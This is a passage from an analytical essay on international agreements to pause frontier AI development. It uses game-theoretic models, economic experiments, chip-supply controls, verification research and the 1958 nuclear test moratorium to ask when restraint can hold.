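The conclusion depends on how much winning is worth, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, a breacher needs only a 56 per cent chance of winning, and even a quick response might not deter it. The chance of catastrophe would have to rise to about a third to bring that threshold back to 75 per cent.

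They also make an exception for breaches that could do catastrophic damage, or secure a decisive lead, before anyone could respond. A ruleset would be safer against those. In April 2025 they didn't find such a breach particularly plausible, because with nearly real-time verification it might have to succeed within hours. By September 2026 Amodei believed that AI had begun to speed up its own development, which may leave less time to respond.

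Easy exit can also make an agreement's collapse more dangerous. States in a verification-based agreement keep large stocks of unrestricted chips, which they could use for forbidden training as soon as the agreement failed. Aarne and Petrie call this a "compute overhang" and expect that it could lead to a very rapid and dangerous race. They observe that the extra danger might discourage cheating. It may deter a government that is calmly weighing a breach, but it would not prevent a collapse that began with a false alarm or a misread inspection.

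The students' experience is another reason for caution, since they had an easy exit and perfect information and still consumed their stock. Two governments are better placed than a group of three or five students, because each would know who had cheated and could retaliate without punishing a third member that had kept its word.

States could use different designs for different models. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could block the training of certain especially dangerous models outright, while developers shared verifiable test results for other powerful ones. They propose this because chips can't check every safety property automatically, but the split also makes sense because abstention is easier to reverse than capability. Retaliation does little good once a rival has built a model that nobody can take back, so it makes most sense for states to give up the freedom to withdraw when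 the agreement covers those especially dangerous models.

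## How many developers must abstain, and whether that number stays fixed

When a party abandons restraint, it does the most harm if too few others remain to keep everyone safe. How many are enough depends on who could build a dangerous system. If any competent developer could, all of them must abstain. If building one takes huge numbers of scarce chips, the few countries that control the supply may be able to stop everyone else. If each developer that races adds some danger, no particular number is enough, but each one that abstains helps a little.

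### When one exception is too many

The economist Jack Hirshleifer pictured a circular island protected by a dike, with each islander building one stretch. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so the islander who builds least determines how safe everybody is. Barrett classed goods of this kind as weakest-link goods, and in *Transnational public goods* (2001) Arce and Sandler trace the idea to Hirshleifer. A generous neighbour can make up for a mean one in a fund for a streetlight, but no islander can make up for another's low stretch. Nobody gains by building higher than the lowest stretch, so each islander does best to match it.

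Restraint fits this description if a single project could bring disaster on everyone. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which proposes an international halt to superintelligence development, argues that one reckless project outside the agreement could undo the benefit of every member state's caution.

Arce and Sandler think the strict form is uncommon among global problems. More often, the smallest contribution matters most but larger ones still help, as in eradicating pests or protecting a network from computer viruses. In one of their examples, two countries each receive a benefit of 4 if both contribute one unit, but only 3 if one contributes two units and the other contributes nothing. Restraint could work this way if the least careful developer causes most but not all of the danger.

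Needing everyone makes restraint fragile even when each party is dependable. If each of five parties has an independent 95 per cent chance of abstaining throughout any given year, the odds that all five last one year are the same 77 per cent as for a single coordinated pause. The chance that all five last five years is 0.95²⁵, or 28 per cent. The odds are much better if restraint can survive a departure or two. Assuming that a party which leaves never comes back, they are:

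| Parties that must still be abstaining after five years | Chance |
|---|---|
| All five | 28% |
| At least four | 68% |
| At least three | 92% |

If every party has to hold out for five years, a group of two succeeds 60 per cent of the time and a group of ten succeeds 8 per cent of the time.

Under an agreement, these chances would be neither independent nor fixed. With a trigger strategy, one departure leads the other four to resume, even if four abstaining would have been enough. The parties also face the same events, such as a technical breakthrough or a war, which may tempt all of them at once. This correlation helps restraint last. If the five always stayed or left together, with the same 95 per cent chance of staying each year, restraint would last five years 77 per cent of the time, because each year would bring one chance of failure instead of five.

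The 95 per cent would also change. If inspections and penalties raised it to 99, the probability of all five abstaining for five years would be 78 per cent. Cheaper training, or a growing belief that the danger has passed, could lower it. The 28 per cent figure is not a forecast, but small risks add up quickly when every developer has to keep abstaining.

### The smallest group that gains by abstaining

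Restraint can benefit those who practise it even when others do not. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1973) used k for the size of the smallest coalition whose members are better off restraining themselves than they would be if nobody did. Outsiders free ride on the coalition and do better still.

The developers who were considering a partial slowdown have such a number. Each one that slows down loses 4 and adds 2 to everybody's safety, with these results:

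| Developers slowing down | Each of them gets | Each of the others gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 6 | (no others) |

Two developers only break even, so k is 3. If safety required all five, k would be 5.

Safety rises by 2 with each developer that joins, including the third, so three is not a provision point. Each of the three could still raise its payoff from 2 to 4 by leaving. An enforceable assurance contract can deal with that incentive. If the contract binds only when at least three developers sign, a developer that sees two signatures will get 2 by signing and 0 by refusing. Schelling's number is the lowest sensible trigger for a pledge, because one that took effect with fewer signatories would leave them no better off than a race.

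A low trigger, however, can leave the remaining developers with no reason to join. Once three developers have slowed down for good, the other two would each gain 4 in safety and lose 4 in progress if both joined. Schelling points out that a coalition can be too large, because it leaves too few outsiders to make a second one worthwhile. The three could threaten to disband unless the others joined, but they would lose their own gains if they carried out the threat.

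Newcomers can also change k, by amounts that depend on the good. Schelling gives three examples from the sea:

- Some shipowners want a lighthouse. If enough of them share the cost, it is worth having however many others use the light for free, so newcomers make no difference.
- Some whalers agree to a limit on their catch. If enough others hunt without limit, no number of restrained whalers will be better off, so what matters is how many stay outside.
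- A harbour clogs up when more than 40 vessels use it. Among 100 owners, 90 could agree to operate a third of the time, which would put 30 of their vessels in the harbour along with the 10 outsiders'. Among 120 owners, all 120 would have to agree.

In the harbour example, adding 20 owners raises k, the number who must join, by 30. Once there are 121 owners, the scheme fails even if they all join. An AI inspectorate is more like the lighthouse, since a few rich members could find it worth funding alone. Abstaining from dangerous development is more like the whaling agreement or the harbour, because new developers can use up the safety that existing developers provide by abstaining.

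Schelling assumes that everyone is identical, so it doesn't matter which individuals join. But AI developers are very unequal. A dozen small companies could abstain without much effect on the frontier, while it might be decisive if one country that makes or owns most of the chips abstained.

### A coalition that controls the chips

MIRI's team relies on this inequality to answer a common objection to a halt, which is that countries outside the agreement could still build superintelligence, and countries inside won't sacrifice their lead only to be overtaken by less cautious ones. The team accepts much of this objection and thinks a halt by the leading country alone would probably fail, because the country in second place would catch up and continue.

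MIRI argues that outsiders can't get far without advanced chips, which very few places can make. American companies, mainly NVIDIA, design most of them. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the processors, in only a couple of plants. The Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of machines that can etch transistors small enough for these chips, and three Korean and American companies dominate the market for the memory they use. China is trying to reproduce each step, but MIRI thinks China is progressing slowly. If the United States, China and their close allies acted together, it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to produce state-of-the-art AI chips.

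The proposed coalition would use that position as follows:

1. Members move their AI chips into monitored clusters and let others verify what the chips are doing. This also stops outsiders from training forbidden models on members' chips through the cloud.
2. Members refuse to export AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to countries that stay out. The chips those countries already own gradually wear out or become obsolete.
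3. Members forbid their citizens and companies to fund, teach, host or otherwise help banned research anywhere in the world.
4. Countries that join get access to supervised computing and, if they are poor, help with the costs. Countries that stay out face measures such as import bans on their AI services.
5. If any state moves credibly towards superintelligence, the coalition escalates from sanctions to cyber operations and then to seizing or disabling hardware.

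This plan needs fewer parties than a worldwide halt, but several of them are indispensable. If China stayed out and kept its chips, or a member sold chip-making machines to outsiders, the coalition would lose much of its control. MIRI calls it vital that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips take part. Members must also abstain, so restraint may still be a weakest-link good within the coalition. Restraint is more likely to succeed with two or three major powers than with every country, for the same reason that two parties did better than ten in the earlier calculation.

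Besides developers who abstain, the plan needs people to inspect clusters, police exports and gather intelligence. MIRI concedes that members have to watch even harmless outsiders, and that this burden is heaviest at the beginning, when there are many outsiders and few members to share the work. It expects large economies such as the United States and China to do much of the initial work.

MIRI offers North Korea and Iran as examples of how countries can respond when a state pursues dangerous technology. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, built nuclear weapons and then faced crippling sanctions. The world has survived that failure to stop a weapons program, but if a single superintelligence project is enough to kill everyone, as MIRI believes, an equivalent failure with AI would be fatal. MIRI accepts that a pause without global coverage cannot eliminate the risk. A partial coalition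 could still be well worth having, since it would make a forbidden project slower and easier to detect.

### Cheaper training raises the number

Control of chips protects the coalition only as long as a dangerous system takes a great many of them. Suppose a frontier training run takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations. As researchers find better methods, developers can reach the same capability with fewer:

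- If efficiency improves threefold a year, the same capability takes 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 3³ operations after three years, or about 1.9 × 10²⁵.
- If it improves sixfold a year, it takes 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 6³, or about 2.3 × 10²⁴.

A developer would then need only a 27th or a 216th of the original computing effort, which many more organisations might be able to manage.

Several estimates are close to threefold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates around threefold after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between suppliers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, compares this figure with an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the training compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, and with Amodei's guess of roughly fourfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on a single scale and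 finds faster improvement than earlier work did, though the results are broadly consistent.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) suggests that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability fell far faster, by something like 16 to 60 times a year between 2023 and 2025. This estimate includes improvements from the further training that developers give a model after the main run. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* thought it too high, partly because newer models are more likely to be tuned to score well on benchmarks, but also thought threefold too low.

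The catch-up rate probably overstates what outsiders could do during a pause. Developers who are catching up can study open models and train their own models on the answers of stronger ones. If restraint holds, nobody will have built a system beyond the agreed limit for them to copy.

A pause on research may slow efficiency gains further, which is partly why MIRI's plan bans some research. If efficiency improved by only 50% a year, the run would still take about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations after three years. However, companies that still serve customers will keep looking for cheaper ways to run their existing models, and some of what they find may also make training cheaper.

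These rates give a rough test of MIRI's claim that a state with little compute would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage. If outsiders' largest possible training run were a hundredth of the required size, they would close the gap in 11.4 years if efficiency grew by 50% a year, 4.2 years if it tripled each year, and 2.6 years if it grew sixfold each year. So the claim looks reasonable if the research ban works and optimistic if it doesn't. Better hardware outside the coalition would shorten all three times.

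Under MIRI's proposed agreement, a technical body could immediately lower the permitted size of a training run if waiting would be dangerous, and the change would stand for 30 days unless the agreement's council objected. But a lower limit brings more data centres under inspection and eventually requires cooperation from countries and companies that weren't needed at the start. Unlike a town that has paid for its bridge, developers could reach the number named in their pledge and find a few years later that it is no longer enough.

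### When nobody knows the number

Uncertainty about the required number can undermine restraint even if that number never changes. Suppose again that each of the five developers loses 4 by abstaining and gains 10 from safety, which is achieved only if enough of them abstain. If they know that all five must abstain, a developer that leaves gets 0 instead of 6. Now suppose the required number is equally likely to be three, four or five. One departure then destroys safety with probability one third, so a developer expects about 6.7 from leaving, which is more than the 6 it gets by staying. Once it leaves, each of the other four expects 2.7 by staying and 3.3 by leaving, and departures continue until no developer abstains.

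If the number of developers who must abstain were equally likely to be four or five, leaving would be worth only 5, and all five would stay. In this example, restraint therefore holds under a little uncertainty about that number but fails under slightly more.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested how people behave in a similar position by putting 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students could exchange nonbinding proposals and pledges.

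When the threshold was known to be 150, eight of ten groups reached it, and groups bought 150.9 chips on average. When it could be anything from 100 to 200, the average fell to 77.2 and every group suffered the loss. When the threshold was known and only the size of the loss was uncertain, between €10 and €20, all ten groups avoided the loss.

Students facing an unknown threshold pledged slightly more than the other students, but 82 per cent of them then bought less than they had pledged. The most common purchase was ten chips, the number available at the low price. AI developers might similarly accept the easier parts of a slowdown and leave the harder parts to others.

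In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) looked for the point at which cooperation gives way. Imagine that everyone else buys enough to be safe wherever the threshold lies. A student who holds back one expensive chip saves €0.95, after allowing for the lost €0.05. Doing so raises the chance of losing €15 by 1 divided by the width of the range. Holding back therefore pays once the range is wider than 15 ÷ 0.95, or 15.8 chips. The students' behaviour changed at about that point:

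| Possible thresholds | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The formula is somewhat encouraging for supporters of restraint, because people can tolerate more uncertainty when they have more to lose. With €150 at stake, the students should have cooperated over a range of uncertainty of up to 158 chips. Likewise, a government that expects a race to end in human extinction should abstain even if it doesn't know exactly how many others must. But a government that thinks the danger is modest, or that the gains from continuing are very large, can tolerate much less uncertainty.

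Later results are less bleak for pooled contributions but worse for weakest-link goods. An experiment in Vienna used a design close to Barrett and Dannenberg's. In one version, each member of a group of ten had to reach the threshold individually. When the threshold was known to be 15 tokens each, nine groups out of ten succeeded. The average chance of success fell to 46 per cent when the threshold could be anything from 14 to 16, and to 15 per cent when it could be anything from 10 to 20. Average contributions barely changed, but a minority gave too little, including the 5 per cent who gave nothing under the wider range, and nobody else could make up for them.

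When the Vienna students could pool their contributions, by contrast, six groups in ten reached a known total. With the wide range, the average chance of reaching the total was 50 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to luck. Most of these students kept their pledges, unlike Barrett and Dannenberg's. The experimenters suggest that practice rounds may have taught the earlier students not to trust one another. In Vienna, being able to exchange pledges raised the share of groups that succeeded from 30 to 90 per cent when each person had a known threshold.

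Developers might learn more about the danger while they abstain. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, studied what happens when better information arrives halfway through a game. Groups of six played for ten rounds, and each member stood to lose 90 per cent of their remaining money if total contributions fell short of a threshold. At first the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240. Some groups then learned that it lay between $108 and $132.

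If the threshold had been $120, the middle of the range, 70 per cent of those groups would have succeeded, compared with 30 per cent of groups that learned nothing new. With only ten groups in each condition, the difference wasn't statistically significant. Among groups given a vaguer warning, of $84 to $156, 40 per cent would have succeeded. Even after the precise warning, only 20 per cent of groups contributed the $132 that would have made them completely safe. If AI developers behaved the same way, research during a pause would have to locate the danger quite precisely before it helped much.

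In all these experiments, people knew the odds, and the threshold didn't rise while they were playing. AI developers have neither advantage. *On the provision of public goods with probabilistic and ambiguous thresholds* finds that uncertainty does the most harm when people don't even know the probabilities, though early and credible commitments help. Lifland proposes that the United States pause before China agrees to anything. That pause would be early, but China might doubt that it would last.

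## Whether a breach can be found and answered in time

However many parties restraint needs, each has to worry that another will secretly resume development. A party that finds out early can restart its own work and recover much of its position, but if it finds out late, it may have lost that position for good. The response window is the time between the start of a secret breach and when responding no longer helps. Restraint is hard to sustain unless the parties can detect a breach within that window, by means they are willing to accept.

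Gan works this out for two countries, a leader and a follower, and concludes that the window closes as a pause goes on.

### A leader, a follower and a six-month lead

The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up what the leader has already learned, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month and at first accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress. Once the leader halts, the follower has less left to copy each month and relies more on its own slow research, so it needs 12 months to make up a six-month lead.

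Under an agreement, both countries stop developing more capable AI but continue safety research, so the gap between them stays the same. If the follower secretly resumes development, the leader has 12 months before the follower overtakes it. Those 12 months include any time the leader needs to restart its own programme, though the main example sets this delay to zero. The leader could also cheat, in which case Gan simply assumes that the follower would have 12 months to respond.

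The payoffs come from a few assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control is worth another 4, which the two share equally if both pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one races and 40 per cent if both do. Racing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Then:

- C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- R = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
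- S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are illustrative, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control.

### How much monitoring is enough, and how much is too much

Monitoring has a rate, m, which is the average number of findings a month that inspectors would make during a breach. The two countries then act in order:

1. The leader proposes a rate, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, they race.
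2. If it accepts, each pays 27m in advance for the monitoring.
3. Each country either abstains or secretly resumes.
4. If only one resumes and inspectors find out within the window, the other chooses whether to restart. Restarting gives both countries R. If it keeps waiting, or if nobody finds the breach in time, the breacher gets T and the other gets S.

A country that breaches is therefore gambling. Findings arrive at random, so the chance that a breach goes unnoticed for a window of w months is e^(−mw). Abstaining is at least as good as breaching when

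C ≥ e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R,

which rearranges to m ≥ ln((T − R)/(C − R))/w. The logarithm measures how tempting a breach is. Here it is ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383, so with a window of 12 months the countries need at least 0.383/12, or 0.0319, findings a month.

The burden of monitoring also has to be small enough for both countries to sign. Restraint is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept a burden above 1.5. The highest rate that both accept is 1.5/27 = 0.0556 findings a month.

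Restraint is possible only if the rate that deters a breach is no higher than the highest rate both parties will pay for. The two rates are equal at what Gan calls the critical window, which is 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, deterring a breach costs more than restraint is worth.

At 0.0319 findings a month, inspectors have a 32 per cent chance of finding a breach within 12 months. As in the repeated five-developer example, this modest chance is enough to deter cheating because a breacher has so much to lose. But a country that breached anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. To cut that to 10 per cent, the two would need 0.192 findings a month, about three and a half times as many as they would pay for.

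A country might well breach anyway if the other had misjudged its payoffs. If an unanswered breach is worth 4.0 to the first country instead of 3.2, the critical window rises to 12.5 months, and no agreement is possible even on the first day.

### Why the window closes

In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months, so a follower that breaches after a year has four times as many chips as it had at the start, which doubles the speed of its research. It then takes less time to catch up than it would have at the start, even though the leader is just as far ahead.

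| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Value of restraint after paying for monitoring | Can restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 | No |

The window shrinks to the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter a breach, but both countries would rather race than pay for it. A fixed inspection standard also becomes inadequate over time. Finding a breach within ten months is fast enough at the start but too slow a year later, when the follower needs only 8.61 months to catch up.

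Growth in compute causes the decline, so an agreement that also limited new chips should slow it. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, restraint could hold only until month 10.9. Training methods that need less compute would presumably shorten that period much as extra chips would.

These dates assume a planned 36-month pause, and a shorter one might avoid the problem. A breach succeeds only if the follower can overtake the leader before the leader restarts on schedule. A follower that waits until month 18.9, when monitoring has become too expensive, needs 6.89 months to overtake. It would not have enough time if the pause were due to end by about month 25.8. It could still narrow the gap, but the payoffs don't include this.

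In this scenario, if the first country to finish developing its AI also ends the danger from the other's programme, the chance of catastrophe falls from 80 per cent when both countries race to 27 per cent with a 12-month pause and 7 per cent with a 24-month pause. If the second programme is also completed, the chance is still 79 per cent with a 24-month pause.

Gan's test case is Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal in which the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. Five years is far longer than the baseline allows, so Plan A would need much cheaper monitoring or some other way to keep the window open.

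### What brings the date forward or puts it off

Gan changes one assumption at a time:

| Change to the baseline | Restraint can hold until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The leader needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | Month 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never possible |
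| The two are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | Month 12.4 |
| The leader would win 55 per cent of control in a race | Month 10.8 |

If monitoring costs half as much, restraint can hold for as long as a breach could succeed, because by month 31.8 too little of the 36-month pause remains for the follower to overtake the leader.

Safety research helps by making restraint more valuable. If the follower has to match the leader's safety research during a 36-month pause, the chance of catastrophe falls from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent, a cut of about a third. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10 per cent risk used to calculate C, which raises C to 2.6 and shortens the critical window to 5.44 months.

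However, the calculation leaves T and R unchanged, as though a country that breached would lose the benefit of the extra safety research. But it would keep much of that knowledge, which would make racing safer too. In Roussel and colleagues' model, safer racing gave states a reason to leave a pause. The estimate of 6.6 months gained from matched research may therefore be too optimistic.

The baseline follower is a weak rival, whose own research runs as slowly as if it had 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Halving the price of monitoring would make an agreement possible, because the critical window would then be 3.45 months, but by Gan's formula restraint would last only about five months.

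If countries are equally advanced, any breach immediately puts the breacher ahead, so the time others have to find and answer it depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. Restraint can never hold if a six-month lead is enough, but can hold for about a year if the lead must be 12 months.

### A refund that may come too late

If a breach is found in time, the country that kept its word can restart development. Restarting works like the refund in the laboratory example, because it gives that country 1.0 instead of 0.6. If the breach is found after the window has closed, the country gets nothing back.

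At the lowest rate that deters a breach, 32 per cent of breaches are found in time. A country whose rival breaches can therefore expect a payoff of about 0.73, roughly a third of the way from S to R. Monitoring takes a further 0.86 from that payoff, which the country does not get back. Even if the breach is found in time, the country ends up with only 0.14, compared with 1.0 if it had refused to sign.

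Monitoring changes the same two payoffs as the mayor's announcements about the dike. It raises S part of the way towards R, and it lowers a breacher's expected payoff from 3.2 to 2.5, equal to the payoff from restraint. Unlike monitoring, the mayor's announcements protected residents completely and cost nothing.

Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium. Leaving aside the cost of monitoring, which both have already paid, a country that expects the other to breach gets 1.0 by breaching too and 0.73 by abstaining. At the lowest rate of findings that deters a breach, a country does equally well by abstaining or breaching if the other abstains, so any doubt that the other will abstain makes breaching the better choice. With more monitoring, a country can have some doubt and still do better by abstaining. At a rate of 0.04 findings a month on the first day, abstaining is the better choice if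 the other country is at least 64 per cent likely to abstain.

So inspectors don't remove the difficulty of getting everyone to start together, which still calls for something like a threshold pledge.

### When restarting is worse than waiting

The threat to restart works only if a country would carry it out. In the baseline it would, because restarting recovers a share of strategic control worth 1.2, which outweighs the 0.8 lost to extra spending and danger. But these payoffs are based on much milder risks than the scenario that produces the 12-month window.

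In that scenario, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. A leader that discovered a breach would rather let the follower overtake it than join such a race. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring could deter it from breaching. Safety research gradually lowers the chance of catastrophe, and after 6.1 months the leader's threat to race becomes believable. By month 10.4, monitoring costs too much. Restraint can therefore hold only between those two points, which leaves open how the countries would maintain it for the first six months.

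If full-speed development carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, a race carries a 28 per cent chance, and the threat to restart is believable from the first day. But restraint is then worth so much less that it can hold only until month 0.1, or until month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

Month 18.9 is therefore not a forecast, and it depends on the risks being neither very high nor very low. Growing alarm may not make restraint easier. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a worse catastrophe always made states more willing to pause. In Gan's model, a more dangerous race makes restraint more valuable, but it also makes the threat that protects restraint harder to believe.

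### Simplifications in Gan's model

Gan's paper is a preprint, and its game covers only two countries and a single review of the agreement. It treats each review date separately and leaves out how a country's choice might affect later reviews. In the game, a country that breaches can't stop and negotiate its way back in. Gan thinks repeated renewal could make agreement easier, because countries would have future cooperation to lose, but false findings and private monitoring could make it harder.

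The model assumes every finding is correct. If inspectors instead had a 1 per cent chance of raising a false alarm each month, and any alarm led to a restart, two countries that both kept their word would have a 30 per cent chance of ending up in a race within 36 months. They could demand stronger evidence before restarting, but gathering it would use up part of the window.

The window also matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. Suppose the follower breaches on the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months. The follower overtakes, but it then has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at about 13 per cent of the leader's speed. After restarting, the leader still reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6. If all that counts is who finishes first, the leader in this example has little to fear from a breach. The danger is much greater if a country could use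 a temporary lead to disable its rival's programme.

The price of 27 per unit of monitoring covers only resources and leaves out the security risk of inspection. This omission probably does more than any other to make restraint look better than it should. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* reports that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections provided assurance but also opportunities for espionage. The treaty that followed left out underground tests, which needed intrusive checks.

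Data centres present the same difficulty, because one cluster may serve customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. An inspector who checks the size of a training run might also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips and where its bottlenecks are. A War on the Rocks article calls for monitoring that separates evidence of compliance from everything else, but says nobody has shown that this can be done against a determined state.

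In the model with a 12-month window, restraint is impossible from the start if monitoring costs more than 47 per unit. If a government valued the secrets it exposed at three-quarters of the resource cost of monitoring, the two together would be just over that limit.

### Choosing the limit to suit the inspectors

A proposal from September 2026 would set the limit on AI based on how much time inspectors need. It is modeled on the former Iran nuclear deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having a bomb. Negotiators call the time a country would need to get a bomb its breakout time.

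Breakout time for AI would be how long a skilled, well-resourced team would need to get from the most capable permitted systems to gravely dangerous ones. The proposal recommends an estimated breakout time of two to three years, so that the actual time is likely to be at least one year. A large margin is sensible because each AI system helps to build the next, which makes the last stage of development the fastest and the hardest to predict.

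Gan's main window ends when the follower overtakes the leader, whereas breakout time ends when anybody reaches a dangerous capability. Breakout time is therefore more useful for a group of several parties, or when the danger comes from someone who never joined. The two measures are closest when the rivals are equal, because a breach then succeeds once the party committing it has advanced a set distance.

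If Gan's formula for that case also held over longer distances, a breakout time of three years would fall to about 17 months after two years of restraint, and to 11 months after three. The proposal allows for this erosion by letting the authorities tighten the limits. They could reduce the number of chips anyone may hold. If a better training method leaked, they could order developers to destroy their most capable models and fall back on weaker ones.

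That would be a lot to ask. The proposal's author thinks that in September 2026, AI capable of improving itself without help was only one or two years away, so a breakout time of two to three years would already require parties to give up some existing models as well as abstain from building more. And the authorities could not lower the limit below the level of the best models that anyone can already download, which the author estimates are only six to eight months behind the leading ones.

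### What inspectors could check by December 2026

In September the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* notes that neither includes a means of verification or enforcement. In mid-November, VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that the incident channel was not yet operating. Later that month the two presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work.

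National rules are often no clearer about inspection. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examines 127 records of AI prohibitions and finds that 56 per cent don't mention who would notice a breach.

The technical outlook depends on what inspectors have to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the work into three tasks:

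1. Inspectors watch the chips in declared data centres, to make sure nobody uses them for forbidden work.
2. They track new chips from the factory to a monitored site.
3. They search for existing chips that nobody has declared.

Koopmanschap and Barten think the first two are achievable. Inspectors can have an entire site switched off if they can't establish what it is being used for, and so few companies make advanced chips that governments could follow or halt production. Finding undeclared chips is the weak point, and it gets harder as developers need fewer of them to build a dangerous system. If governments track every new chip, however, the search is needed mainly at the start of an agreement. Their assessment covers only technical feasibility and leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty objections.

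Gan assumes that the cost of monitoring stays fixed while the window for finding and answering a breach shrinks. If smaller projects become dangerous and are harder to find, each one will also cost more to find, and restraint will fail earlier than his dates suggest.

Much of the new technology deals with declared sites. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that would record the data entering and leaving a cluster in a form that both sides could trust. It does not address undeclared computing.

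Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a working prototype, built by Anthropic and academic partners, that proves a particular model produced a particular reply. An evaluator could use it to confirm that a company is serving customers the same model the evaluator tested. Verifying a proof for a request of 1,024 tokens, or pieces of text, takes about 17 seconds. But producing replies with proofs takes around 72 times as much work per chip as producing them normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. If spot checks were enough, proving one reply in a thousand would add only about 7 per cent to the work. The proofs would not reveal what a company was doing on its other chips.

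Researchers from both countries are at least working on the problem together. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, discuss verification through oversight, technical proof and infrastructure. They say the mechanisms vary in maturity and want more research and testing. *Verification for International AI Governance* argues that research done now can reduce both the cost of later agreements and the security concerns they raise. In Gan's example, halving the cost of monitoring is worth about a year of restraint.

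David (in Somerville) (2026) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that if countries agreed to stop training today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. He says he is not an expert, but his view fits the other evidence. Better verification tools would let countries switch the data centres back on.

Shutting down makes restraint more expensive because companies can no longer serve their customers. If it doubled the cost of pausing in Gan's example from 0.2 to 0.4, the critical window would rise to 10.9 months and restraint could hold for only about four months. But inspectors can check that a building is idle more easily than they can tell what its chips are computing. If shutting down also halved the cost of monitoring, the critical window would fall to about 5.5 months and restraint could hold for just over two years.

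## What past moratoria and the AI companies' own pauses show

On 31 October 1958 the United States and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons, on the understanding that the Soviet Union would stop too. The pause lasted almost three years without a treaty. It is probably the closest historical match to AI developers agreeing to hold back while they work out how to inspect one another.

### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–1961

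An earlier attempt had failed. In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop testing but reserved the right to resume if the others continued. The Americans and British went ahead with tests they had already planned, and the Soviets resumed in September.

In August, President Eisenhower had offered to suspend American tests for a year, starting on the day talks on a ban opened in Geneva. He would renew the suspension year by year if the powers set up working inspections and made progress on disarmament. A fixed date solved the problem of who should go first, but it encouraged a rush. The Americans carried out 37 tests in Nevada in the seven weeks before the deadline, and the Soviets carried out two more just after it. Eisenhower kept to the suspension despite those two tests, and all three powers then stopped testing.

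They watched one another from outside, with seismometers and with aircraft that collected radioactive dust. These methods worked well for large explosions in the atmosphere but badly for small ones underground. Experts from both blocs had estimated that 160 to 170 control posts on land could identify explosions down to about five kilotons, roughly a third of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built the posts.

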